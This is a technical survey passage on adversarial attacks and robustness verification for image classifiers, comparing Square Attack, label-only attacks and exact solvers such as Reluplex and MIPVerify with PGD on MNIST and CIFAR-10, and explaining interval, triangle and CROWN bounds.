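Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, make no attempt to estimate a gradient. Their attack is a random search guided by scores. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε it works as follows:

1. Raise or lower each one-pixel-wide column of the image by ε at random, separately for each colour channel.
2. Pick a square at a random position. In each colour channel, push all its pixels to the top of their allowed range or all of them to the bottom.
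3. Query the network. Keep the change if it reduces the correct class's lead, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the network makes an error or the queries run out.

In one of their MNIST experiments, the first squares cover 80% of the 28-by-28-pixel image, so each is 25 pixels wide. The schedule halves the area eight times, down to squares 2 pixels wide.

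The square shape matters because the first layer of an image classifier usually applies small square filters across the image. A square of changed pixels completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. Against one ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, compared with 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

Apart from the original image, Square Attack tries only corners of the threat set, where each pixel is at one end of its range. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie at or near corners, so this restriction matters little in practice. But Square Attack would miss an error that lies strictly inside the set, like the narrow spike constructed in the section on theory, however many queries it made.

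### Random search beats gradients on MNIST

Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack, with 5,000 queries per image. The table shows the accuracy of the two networks of Mądry and colleagues under each component of AutoAttack, at the limits used to train them.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 90.57% | 44.28% |
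| FAB | 93.69% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| All four | 88.50% | 44.04% |

On MNIST, Square Attack broke two more images in every hundred than either version of Auto-PGD. The other three attacks together broke just six images out of 10,000 that Square Attack had missed. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points, and on the ninth it tied with another attack at 0% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was weaker than both versions of Auto-PGD, and testing with it alone would have overstated the network's robustness by nine percentage points.

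Of the results from gradient-free attacks, the MNIST result is the strongest evidence against the idea that a network that withstands PGD will withstand every other attack, because the attack stayed within the threat set used in training. It doesn't contradict the conjecture as Mądry and colleagues worded it, since Square Attack is not a gradient method.

The damage is small, though, and part of it comes from unequal computing budgets. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy had a single run of 100 steps, whereas Mądry and colleagues had already lowered accuracy to 89.3% with 20 restarts of PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues lowered it to 88.25% by giving Square Attack 50 restarts of 20,000 queries, while the best known attack with full access to the network lowered it to 88.13%. With a large computing budget, then, attacks with full access found about as many errors as Square Attack. On the MNIST network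 trained with TRADES, random search did lower the best known figure, from 93.33% to 92.58%.

### Thresholds in the MNIST network

One proposed explanation for the difference between the datasets is the kind of robustness the MNIST network learned. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that filters in the first layer of their network had become thresholds that compute max(0, αx − β) for a pixel of brightness x. The output is zero until the brightness passes β/α. If β/α is 0.5, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot affect the filter's output by brightening a black pixel.

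The same filter can hide errors from a gradient attack, because its slope below the threshold is zero. For example, if a pixel at the edge of a pen stroke has brightness 0.3, the attacker may set it anywhere from 0 to 0.6. PGD gets no signal from this filter unless the random start puts the pixel above 0.5, a one-in-six chance. Square Attack can set the pixel to 0.6 in one move and measure the effect. This explanation follows from the shape of the filter, but confirming that it accounts for the two-point gap would take an experiment that removes the thresholds.

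Networks have less opportunity to learn this kind of protection on CIFAR-10. The colour values are spread over the whole range, so many lie close to any threshold. The attacker's limit is about a tenth of the MNIST limit, so the gradient at one point is a better guide to the rest of the threat set. Gradients also save more work on CIFAR-10, because one gradient covers all 3,072 colour values of an image, while random search needs a query for every guess.

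Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured how much robustness thresholding alone provides. They rounded every pixel to black or white before passing the image to an otherwise standard network. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, this network kept 64% accuracy under all their attacks combined, compared with 0% for a network without rounding and 88% for the PGD-trained network.

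They conclude that PGD training does "not much better than simple input binarization". The median size of the smallest successful change was 0.34 for both networks, which supports this. But a 24-point gap at the limit used in training is large. Rounding probably explains a good part of the MNIST network's robustness, and PGD training adds something to it.

### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a small change has helped until the network's answer changes. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues therefore starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original:

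1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original image the same.
2. If the network still makes an error, take a short step towards the original.
3. Keep the new point if the network still makes an error there, and otherwise go back.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. If far fewer than half the sideways steps keep the input misclassified, it shortens them. On ordinarily trained networks, it found perturbations about as small as those found by leading gradient attacks.

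The Boundary Attack minimises ℓ2 distance. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) introduced a label-only attack for ℓ∞ limits. The attack considers only directions in which every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down, and looks for the one in which an error is nearest. It starts with all pixels going up, then reverses the direction of change in a block of pixels and checks whether the network still makes an error at the shortest distance found so far. If the network doesn't, the attack drops that direction after a single query; if it does, the attack uses a binary search to find the shorter distance. The blocks become smaller as the search continues.

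Chen and Gu ran RayS with 40,000 queries per image on five CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images at a limit of 0.031, essentially the usual training limit of 8/255. Both PGD attacks took 100 steps, and the margin loss is Carlini and Wagner's.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
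| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

RayS found slightly fewer errors than the gradient attacks in networks trained with PGD or TRADES, but far more in networks trained with the other three methods, even though it had much less information. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of networks trained with those three methods to between 34% and 37%, mainly by following the gradients of a different loss. The earlier gradient attacks therefore missed errors in large part because of the loss they used.

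The Square Attack column supports this. On all five networks, Square Attack came within 1.2 points of PGD on the margin loss. The two attacks search in different ways but optimize the same quantity, and they apparently missed many of the same errors. Chen and Gu argue that a surrogate loss can be a poor measure of how close an image is to being misclassified, while RayS compares distances to actual errors. An attack that uses no gradients but relies on a similar loss is therefore less independent of PGD than it looks.

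### Weak ℓ2 robustness in the MNIST network

Label-only attacks also revealed a much larger failure outside the training threat set. Schott and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 1.5. An iterated gradient attack left accuracy at 88%. Estimating the gradients numerically gave the same result, as the warning from Brendel and colleagues would suggest. The label-only Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 37%, and all the ℓ2 attacks together reduced it to 35%.

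According to Schott and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance to the nearest error of more than 5 for their PGD-trained network. The Boundary Attack found errors at a median distance of 1.4, not far above the 1.1 for an ordinarily trained network. Another label-only attack adds black and white specks until the network makes an error, then restores as many pixels as it can while preserving the error. With at most 12 changed pixels, it reduced the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 0%, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

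These perturbations typically change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, so they don't refute the network's ℓ∞ robustness at that limit. They are still evidence that PGD can miss errors, because the gradient attacks searched the same ℓ2 set as the Boundary Attack and missed most of the errors in it.

### Searching the linear regions of a ReLU network

An attack that uses the structure of ReLU networks confirmed this finding. Inputs that activate the same neurons form a flat-sided region on which the network is linear. Within one region, finding the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error is a convex quadratic program, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Solving this program in every region would give the true worst case, but there are far too many regions.

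Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, describe an attack that checks a random selection of regions. It picks a random point near the smallest successful perturbation found so far, finds the smallest successful perturbation in the region around that point, and keeps the result if it is smaller. The attacker needs the network's weights, but the attack is gradient-free in the sense that it doesn't use gradient ascent on the loss.

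An exact solver found the smallest adversarial perturbation for 50 test images on two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden neurons. The region search matched its result for every image. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack returned perturbations up to 1.45 times as large as necessary.

The original attack was limited to networks of about 10,000 neurons. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended it to more than 2.8 million. They avoided storing the boundaries of each region by computing the necessary quantities with forward and backward passes through the network. They then attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues on 500 test images:

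| Attack | ℓ2 ≤ 1.5 | ℓ2 ≤ 2.0 | ℓ2 ≤ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 88.6% | 81.2% | 75.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 74.8% | 53.6% | 24.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 77.6% | 64.4% | 53.8% |
| Linear regions | 25.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

At an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, PGD with 10,000 restarts overstated the network's robustness by at least 50 percentage points. In a separate test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a single run of the ℓ2 version of Square Attack left the network with 16.7% accuracy at the same limit.

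Thresholds would explain why so many restarts helped so little. A random point at an ℓ2 distance of 2 differs from the original by only about 2/√784, or 0.07, in a typical pixel. If the threshold is near 0.5, nearly every restart leaves the black pixels below it, where the filter's slope is zero. An attacker who concentrates the change in a few pixels can raise nine black pixels to 0.5 even with a limit of 1.5. The more successful attacks either concentrate the change, as Square Attack does, or start from a distant image and work inwards, as the region search does from training images of other classes.

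Most of the errors that PGD missed in this experiment were outside the set it had searched during training. Croce and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with ℓ2 PGD at a limit of 2.0. At that limit, PGD with 10,000 restarts reduced accuracy to 67.2% and the region search reduced it to 68.0%, so PGD was, if anything, the slightly stronger attack. On their smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the region search stayed within 1.4 points of the best gradient attack at every limit, although plain PGD sometimes fell 20 points behind Carlini and Wagner's attack.

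After PGD training, PGD therefore seems to find a network's errors fairly well within the training threat set. This may not hold for another threat set, even for the same network.

### What a failed search can show

When an attack with a fixed number of queries fails, the attack may be weak rather than the network robust. Chen and Gu ran three label-only attacks on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.4% accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy fell to 85.1% under SignOPT, 76.8% under HSJA and 54.0% under RayS, the newest of the three. Testing with SignOPT alone would have made the network look almost perfectly robust.

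On the PGD-trained MNIST network, raising the number of Square Attack queries per image from 5,000 to a million lowered accuracy by only 0.31 points. This suggests that the attack was close to the lowest accuracy it could reach, which may still be above the true robust accuracy. The threat set around an MNIST image has up to 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, or about 10²³⁶. The search uses the network's scores to avoid visiting them all, but it isn't guaranteed to find every error. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove only that a variant of their attack, on a smooth loss and with no limit on the perturbation, approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which need not be the worst case.

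When an attack fails because it runs out of queries, the result is more informative about attackers who can only query the network, because it gives some idea of how many queries they would need. A better attack might still need fewer, as the comparison between SignOPT and RayS shows.

Comparing a gradient-free attack with PGD is also a practical test for gradient masking. On an MNIST network trained with a form of logit pairing, accuracy was 62.4% under one run of PGD and 6.1% under one run of Square Attack. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to lower accuracy to 4.1%. On another MNIST network, trained with a penalty on the size of its logits, accuracy was 70.6% under one run of PGD, 5.0% under PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 2.6% under one run of Square Attack.

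## Exact solvers: the true worst case on small networks

A complete verifier accounts for every point in the threat set, so it can find errors that every attack has missed. Because exact verification is NP-complete, most exact results come from small networks. On those networks, we can compare the worst case PGD finds with the true worst case.

### Reluplex

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that none exist. To test an image, the user specifies that the input lies in the threat set, that each neuron's output is computed correctly from its inputs, and that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Any solution gives an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, no attack in the threat set can succeed on that image.

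All of these conditions are linear except the ReLUs. The simplex method is a standard, efficient algorithm for linear conditions, and Katz and colleagues built their solver Reluplex by extending it to ReLUs. Reluplex stores each ReLU as two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It lets the two temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs one broken condition at a time.

Their worked example is a network with one input x, two hidden ReLUs that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds the two. Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex proceeds as follows:

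1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two ReLUs' outputs, so the solver raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. The solver raises its input to 0.5.
4. That input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output of 0 is already correct.

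Every condition now holds, so the answer is yes, and the solver reached it without assuming which ReLUs were active. When repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU active and one with it inactive. Katz and colleagues set it to split on a ReLU only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the range of other neurons, which can determine whether they are active. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

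Katz and colleagues also ran Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of these networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. The best of the other five solved three.

Reluplex determines whether a threat set of a given size contains an error. To find the distance to the nearest error, the user runs it repeatedly in a binary search. If there is an error within 0.05 but none within 0.025, the next run checks 0.0375. Larger threat sets take much longer to check. For one input to an aircraft network, proving that there was no error within 0.01 took six seconds, and proving it for 0.1 took four hours.

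### The provable distance to the nearest error

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this search to test whether PGD training moves errors further from the original image. They measured minimal distortion, the smallest change that makes a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. They trained two small MNIST networks of the same design, one in the ordinary way and one with PGD. Each had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and about 20,000 weights. For each of ten test images and each of its nine wrong classes, they ran Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, then used Reluplex to search for a smaller change, to a precision of 0.001. The table gives their ℓ∞ results.

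| | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that Reluplex finished, out of 90 | 38 | 81 |
| Average minimal distortion, in the 35 cases finished for both | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| Average distortion found by the gradient attack, same cases | 0.042 | 0.18 |

PGD training raised the minimal distortion 4.2-fold. No attack, existing or future, can find closer errors in those cases, apart from the small search tolerance. PGD training therefore removed nearby errors from this network. Uesato and colleagues worried that adversarial training might lower the measured loss only by hiding errors from the attack, but that does not explain this improvement.

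The 4.2-fold figure may be higher than the typical improvement because, on the ordinary network, Reluplex tended to finish the cases in which an error was close. The gradient attack's average distortion there was 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 in all 90. If we include all 90 cases, using the closest error found before time ran out in the unfinished ones, the average distance rises from 0.061 to 0.203 with PGD training, a 3.3-fold increase. In 7 of the 35 cases, PGD training moved the nearest error closer, by 12.8% on average.

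The gradient attack came within about 12% of the minimal distortion, on average, on both networks. Carlini and colleagues take this as support for the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, and as evidence that PGD training does not overfit to gradient attacks, since errors hidden from gradient attacks would have widened the gap on the PGD-trained network. This inference is reasonable for so small a network, and it is stronger because the attack they measured differed from the one used in training.

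Some misses were much larger than the average. For the digit 9 on the PGD-trained network, the true minimum was 21% to 47% better than the attack's result. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image led away from the nearest error, and the attack settled in a worse local minimum. Taking random steps before following the gradient did not help much. But when Carlini and colleagues first took a small step from the original image towards the true nearest error, the attack found it. The gradients could therefore lead to the error, but only from starting points that random steps rarely reached.

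An attack can overestimate the distance to the nearest error and still measure robust accuracy correctly. Suppose the nearest error for an image is at 0.165 and the closest one the attack finds is at 0.18. At a limit of 0.1 there is no error to find, and at 0.2 the attack finds one. It misses the error only when the limit is between 0.165 and 0.18. How far the measured accuracy is off therefore depends on how many images have their nearest error just inside the limit, and counting them requires exact answers for a whole test set.

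### The mixed-integer encoding

Reluplex was too slow for that. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake expressed the same question as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their solver, MIPVerify, found minimal distortions on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

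Consider a ReLU with input x and output y = max(0, x). Suppose that over the whole threat set x stays between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. The encoding adds one variable, a, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it isn't:

$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

If a = 0, the third condition becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. The first condition then requires x ≤ 0, as it should for an inactive ReLU. The fourth becomes y ≤ x − l, which holds because x is never below l.

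If a = 1, the fourth condition becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. The second condition then requires x ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which holds automatically because x never exceeds u. The conditions therefore allow exactly the two behaviours of a ReLU.

A ReLU needs the extra variable only if it is unstable, meaning that its input can be positive at some points of the threat set and negative at others. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and y is x. If u is at most 0, y is always 0. The solver therefore tries to show that as many ReLUs as possible are stable before the main search. It first computes rough limits for each neuron from the limits of the previous layer. If the range includes zero, it solves a linear program, which takes longer but gives tighter limits. It also discards any wrong class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest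 possible score.

Limits computed for one image's threat set are much tighter than limits that hold for every possible image. On one MNIST network, using the looser limits raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

During the main search, the solver can begin by letting every a take any value from 0 to 1. This gives an ordinary linear program that allows every output the network can produce, plus some it can't. If none of these outputs is a misclassification, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver may have to branch by solving one smaller problem with a chosen a set to 0 and another with it set to 1. In the worst case, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of problems.

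### Why PGD-trained networks take longer

Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with identical layers, both trained for an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. One was trained to minimise an upper bound on the loss, computed from a linear relaxation, and the other was trained against PGD attacks.

| | Relaxation-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs | 4,804 | 4,804 |
| Unstable ReLUs per image | 121 | 546 |
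| Classes discarded before the search | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Average time per image | 3.5 s | 136 s |

With 121 unstable ReLUs there are up to 10³⁶ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and with 546 up to 10¹⁶⁴. The solver does not have to check nearly all of these, and even on the PGD-trained network it resolved more than half of the images without branching. But the hardest 1% of images required more than 20,000 linear programs each, which raises the average.

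The difference probably arises because the training methods minimise different quantities. Every unstable ReLU loosens a linear relaxation, so training to minimise the relaxed bound favours ReLUs that stay stable throughout the threat set. The relaxation-trained network seems to have learned to keep its ReLUs stable only up to its training limit, because the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the limit passed 0.102. PGD training minimises the loss only at individual points, so it does not directly favour networks that are easy to verify.

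Other networks in the study show that verification time depends more on how many ReLUs are unstable than on the training method. A PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs in two fully connected layers had only 55 unstable ones and took 3.7 seconds per image to verify. A network trained with a semidefinite relaxation had 298 unstable ReLUs out of 500 and took 312 seconds. Setting 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero cut the time to 70 seconds and barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images. Tjeng and colleagues trained both of their PGD networks with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so networks from plain PGD training may be harder to verify than these figures suggest.

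### PGD's misses over a whole test set

Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver on the 10,000 MNIST test images, generally with a limit of 20 minutes per image. They report adversarial error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies at some point in the threat set, which includes the original image. Adversarial error equals 100% minus the true robust accuracy. The table gives results at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. Its last two columns show the lowest and highest adversarial error that the solver's results allow.

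| Network | No attack | PGD | Solver, lowest | Solver, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, fully connected | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| PGD-trained, convolutional | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| Relaxation-trained, convolutional | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |

For the fully connected network, the solver determined whether each image could be misclassified under an allowed change, so the true robust accuracy is exactly 90.26%. The PGD estimate was 90.97%, which is 0.71 percentage points too high. Of the images the network classified correctly, 572 could be misclassified after some allowed change, and PGD failed to find such a change for 71 of them, or about one in eight.

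On the PGD-trained convolutional network, PGD missed errors on at least 11 images. The solver ran out of time on 300 others, so the true adversarial error could be from 4.21% to 7.21%. That range is too wide to tell whether the network is more or less robust than the relaxation-trained network of the same shape, whose exact adversarial error is 4.38%.

The 71 images show that a network can withstand PGD on an image and still fail under another allowed change to it. But PGD's estimate of robust accuracy over the test set was off by less than a percentage point on the fully connected network. PGD also missed about the same share of vulnerable images on the relaxation-trained network (27 of 249), so training against PGD did not obviously make the remaining errors harder for PGD to find. Marro and Lombardi's later comparison with an exact solver was similarly favourable to the attacks.

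The test was easier than the usual one for MNIST. Its limit was 0.1, a third of the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. Tjeng and colleagues had also trained the fully connected network against attacks with a higher limit, 0.15.

### Larger misses at larger limits

PGD did much worse at larger limits. Each row below describes a separate relaxation-trained network with the same convolutional design. For each network, the solver determined whether every image was vulnerable. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD failed to break, counting only images the network classified correctly without an attack.

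| ε | No attack | PGD | Exact adversarial error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a perturbation limit of 0.4, PGD underestimated the adversarial error by almost ten percentage points. The network was not trained specifically to resist PGD, so gradient search can miss a large share of a network's errors even when training has not favored errors that are hard for it to find. This is evidence against relying on PGD as a test at large limits.

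The implications for PGD training are less clear, because a PGD-trained network has a different loss surface and the study contains no exact results for one above 0.1. PGD training removes errors that PGD can find, so the network could have fewer errors in total but a higher proportion that PGD misses. With more restarts or another loss, PGD might also have found some of the errors it missed in the study. On the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, at a limit of 0.3, the strongest known attacks found errors on only about one more image in a hundred than PGD with 20 restarts. This suggests that the gap between PGD and the true worst case is smaller for PGD-trained networks, but the comparison didn't use an exact solver, so there may be errors that none of the attacks found.

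PGD tends to miss errors when the nearest one lies just inside the limit. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that this is because errors then usually occupy less of the threat set, so fewer starting points lead to one. PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger limits, even when the nearest error was at the same distance.

They point out that this suggests a way to make a network look robust to PGD when it isn't, by training it so that as many of its errors as possible lie just inside the limit. PGD training could in principle push a network towards this state by accident, because it removes the errors that PGD finds most easily. The small gap on the fully connected network suggests that this did not happen much there.

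### Rounding errors can void a proof

Exact solvers usually reason about an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds after each operation, and most solvers also round, for speed. Katz and colleagues had Reluplex check its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps of a certain kind and rebuild its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee them.

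Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned rounding into an attack on MIPVerify. They used PGD and an extra term that makes ReLUs more stable to train one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. From the images that the solver had declared robust, they picked 32 in each dataset and attacked each as follows:

1. Darken the image until the solver can only just prove it robust, so that darkening it by a further ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
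2. Use the solver to find the allowed perturbation that brings a wrong class closest to winning.
3. Nudge the pixels at random by less than a millionth, staying inside the threat set, until rounding tips the network into an error.

They tried the attack on five standard ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, which round differently. It succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. In each successful case, the running network made an error that the solver had proved could not exist.

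Jia and Rinard had adjusted these images to be only just provably safe, so their success rate does not show how often proofs fail on ordinary test images. Rounding also casts doubt only on verdicts that an image is safe. Anyone can check the 71 errors that PGD missed on the fully connected network, but the claim that there are no others depends on the solver's assumption of exact arithmetic.

One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a small example of why this could matter. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. They tested eight general software verifiers on 912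 problems from neural-network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. Tools that can check real code are therefore much less capable than those that check an idealised network.

More recent work suggests that rounding is a small problem for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied a different kind of proof, based on a bound on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. On three untampered networks, Murray found false proofs only for ℓ2 distances of about two millionths or less. A PGD search found none for ordinary test images at the usual distance limits.

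Murray then altered the weights of an MNIST network to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect at the output. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic but makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. After the change, the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 proofs for test images. After a similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 7.9% of the proofs. Exact solvers have less protection against rounding errors than this method because they leave no safety margin between a proof and the nearest error. But Murray's results give little reason to think that rounding seriously distorts comparisons such as those of Tjeng and colleagues, whose networks had ordinary weights.

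Another option is to avoid rounding errors altogether. Some devices run networks using only integers, and *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) encodes that arithmetic bit by bit in the mixed-integer program. The proof then covers the computation the device performs.

### How far exact methods reach

A network's size is a poor predictor of whether an exact solver can handle it. In 2017 Carlini and colleagues put the limit at a few hundred neurons. Soon afterwards, Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, using a perturbation limit of 8/255, and it ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. That network was relaxation-trained, had only 1,906 unstable ReLUs on average, and misclassified 73% of unaltered images. The solver left ten times as large a share of images undecided on the PGD-trained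 convolutional network for MNIST, which was less than a twentieth of the size.

A larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable, so exact results for PGD-trained networks tend to be for small ε. Jia and Rinard used 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a quarter of the usual 8/255, and still needed the extra training term for stability.

Researchers continue to develop both approaches. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2025 competition, still uses the mixed-integer encoding, but only for smaller networks. On larger ones, it combines fast bounds with branching. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list test problems on networks with up to 138 million parameters. Some problems for the largest network let the attacker change only one pixel, which is far easier to verify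 than a change to the whole image. Manino and colleagues say that the best tools can check robustness in some networks with more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult.

One set of problems in the competition is directly relevant because it uses two small vision transformers trained mainly with PGD on CIFAR-10. Vision transformers are image classifiers that process a picture as a series of patches. Each of these two has about 70,000 parameters and classifies roughly 60% of unaltered images correctly. The set's organisers discarded most images for which 1,000 restarts of PGD found an error, along with those that a simple bound could prove safe. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network and gave the tools 100 seconds per image. We would learn most about what PGD misses from exact answers on these images, but the perturbation limit is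 only 1/255, an eighth of the usual one.

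## Provable bounds on larger networks: the gap between attacks and certificates

When a network is too large to verify exactly, a verifier can still compute an upper bound on how far any wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's score within the threat set. If the bound is below zero, the image is provably safe from every attack in the set. On PGD-trained networks, many images have neither a proof of safety nor a known successful attack. How robust PGD training makes these networks depends on how many of those images have adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

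### Three bounds on one small network

A network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, is enough to show how the bounds work:

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\; x_1-x_2)$$

Suppose the network is safe as long as y stays below 2.5. If both ReLUs are active, y equals 2x₁. If only one is active, y equals x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these can exceed 2, so the network is safe.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Here each ReLU's input lies between −2 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2, which gives y ≤ 4. This bound is loose because the two ReLUs cannot both reach 2 at once, since the first reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1.

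The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on its input. For a ReLU with input x between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, it replaces y = max(0, x) with three linear conditions:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}$$

On a graph, these conditions enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. (The mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues gives the same triangle when its yes-or-no variable may take fractional values.) With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper edge is x/2 + 1. Adding the upper edges for the two ReLUs gives

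$$y \le \frac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1-x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

This bound is tighter than 4 but still above 2.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, for example, the second ReLU receives 0 and outputs 0, but the triangle relaxation allows it to output 1.

Maximising over all the triangles takes a linear program, which is slow for large networks. CROWN, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe it, replaces the linear program with a calculation that runs quickly on a graphics processor (GPU). To bound an output from above, it works backwards:

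1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with a straight line. If its weight is positive, use the upper edge of the triangle. If its weight is negative, use a line αx below the ReLU, with any slope α from 0 to 1.
3. The result is linear in the outputs of the layer before. Repeat until it is linear in the pixels.
4. Maximise this linear function over the threat set. For a function a·x + c and an ℓ∞ limit of ε around an image x₀, the maximum is a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖₁.

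The last step is the same calculation that makes FGSM exact on a linear classifier. In the small network both weights are positive, so CROWN also gives x₁ + 2 and a bound of 3. When some weights are negative, the result depends on the slopes α. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so a verifier can use gradient ascent to find slopes that give a tighter one, a method called α-CROWN.

### Branch and bound

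No choice of slopes brings the bound for the small network below 3. Branch and bound brings it below 3 by treating the active and inactive cases of an unstable ReLU separately, as exact solvers do, so this ReLU needs no relaxation. The verifier discards any case whose bound is below the limit and splits the others again.

| Case | y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No split | both ReLUs relaxed | 3 |
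| First ReLU inactive | max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 2 |
| First ReLU active | x₁ + x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 3 |
| First active, second active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| First active, second inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

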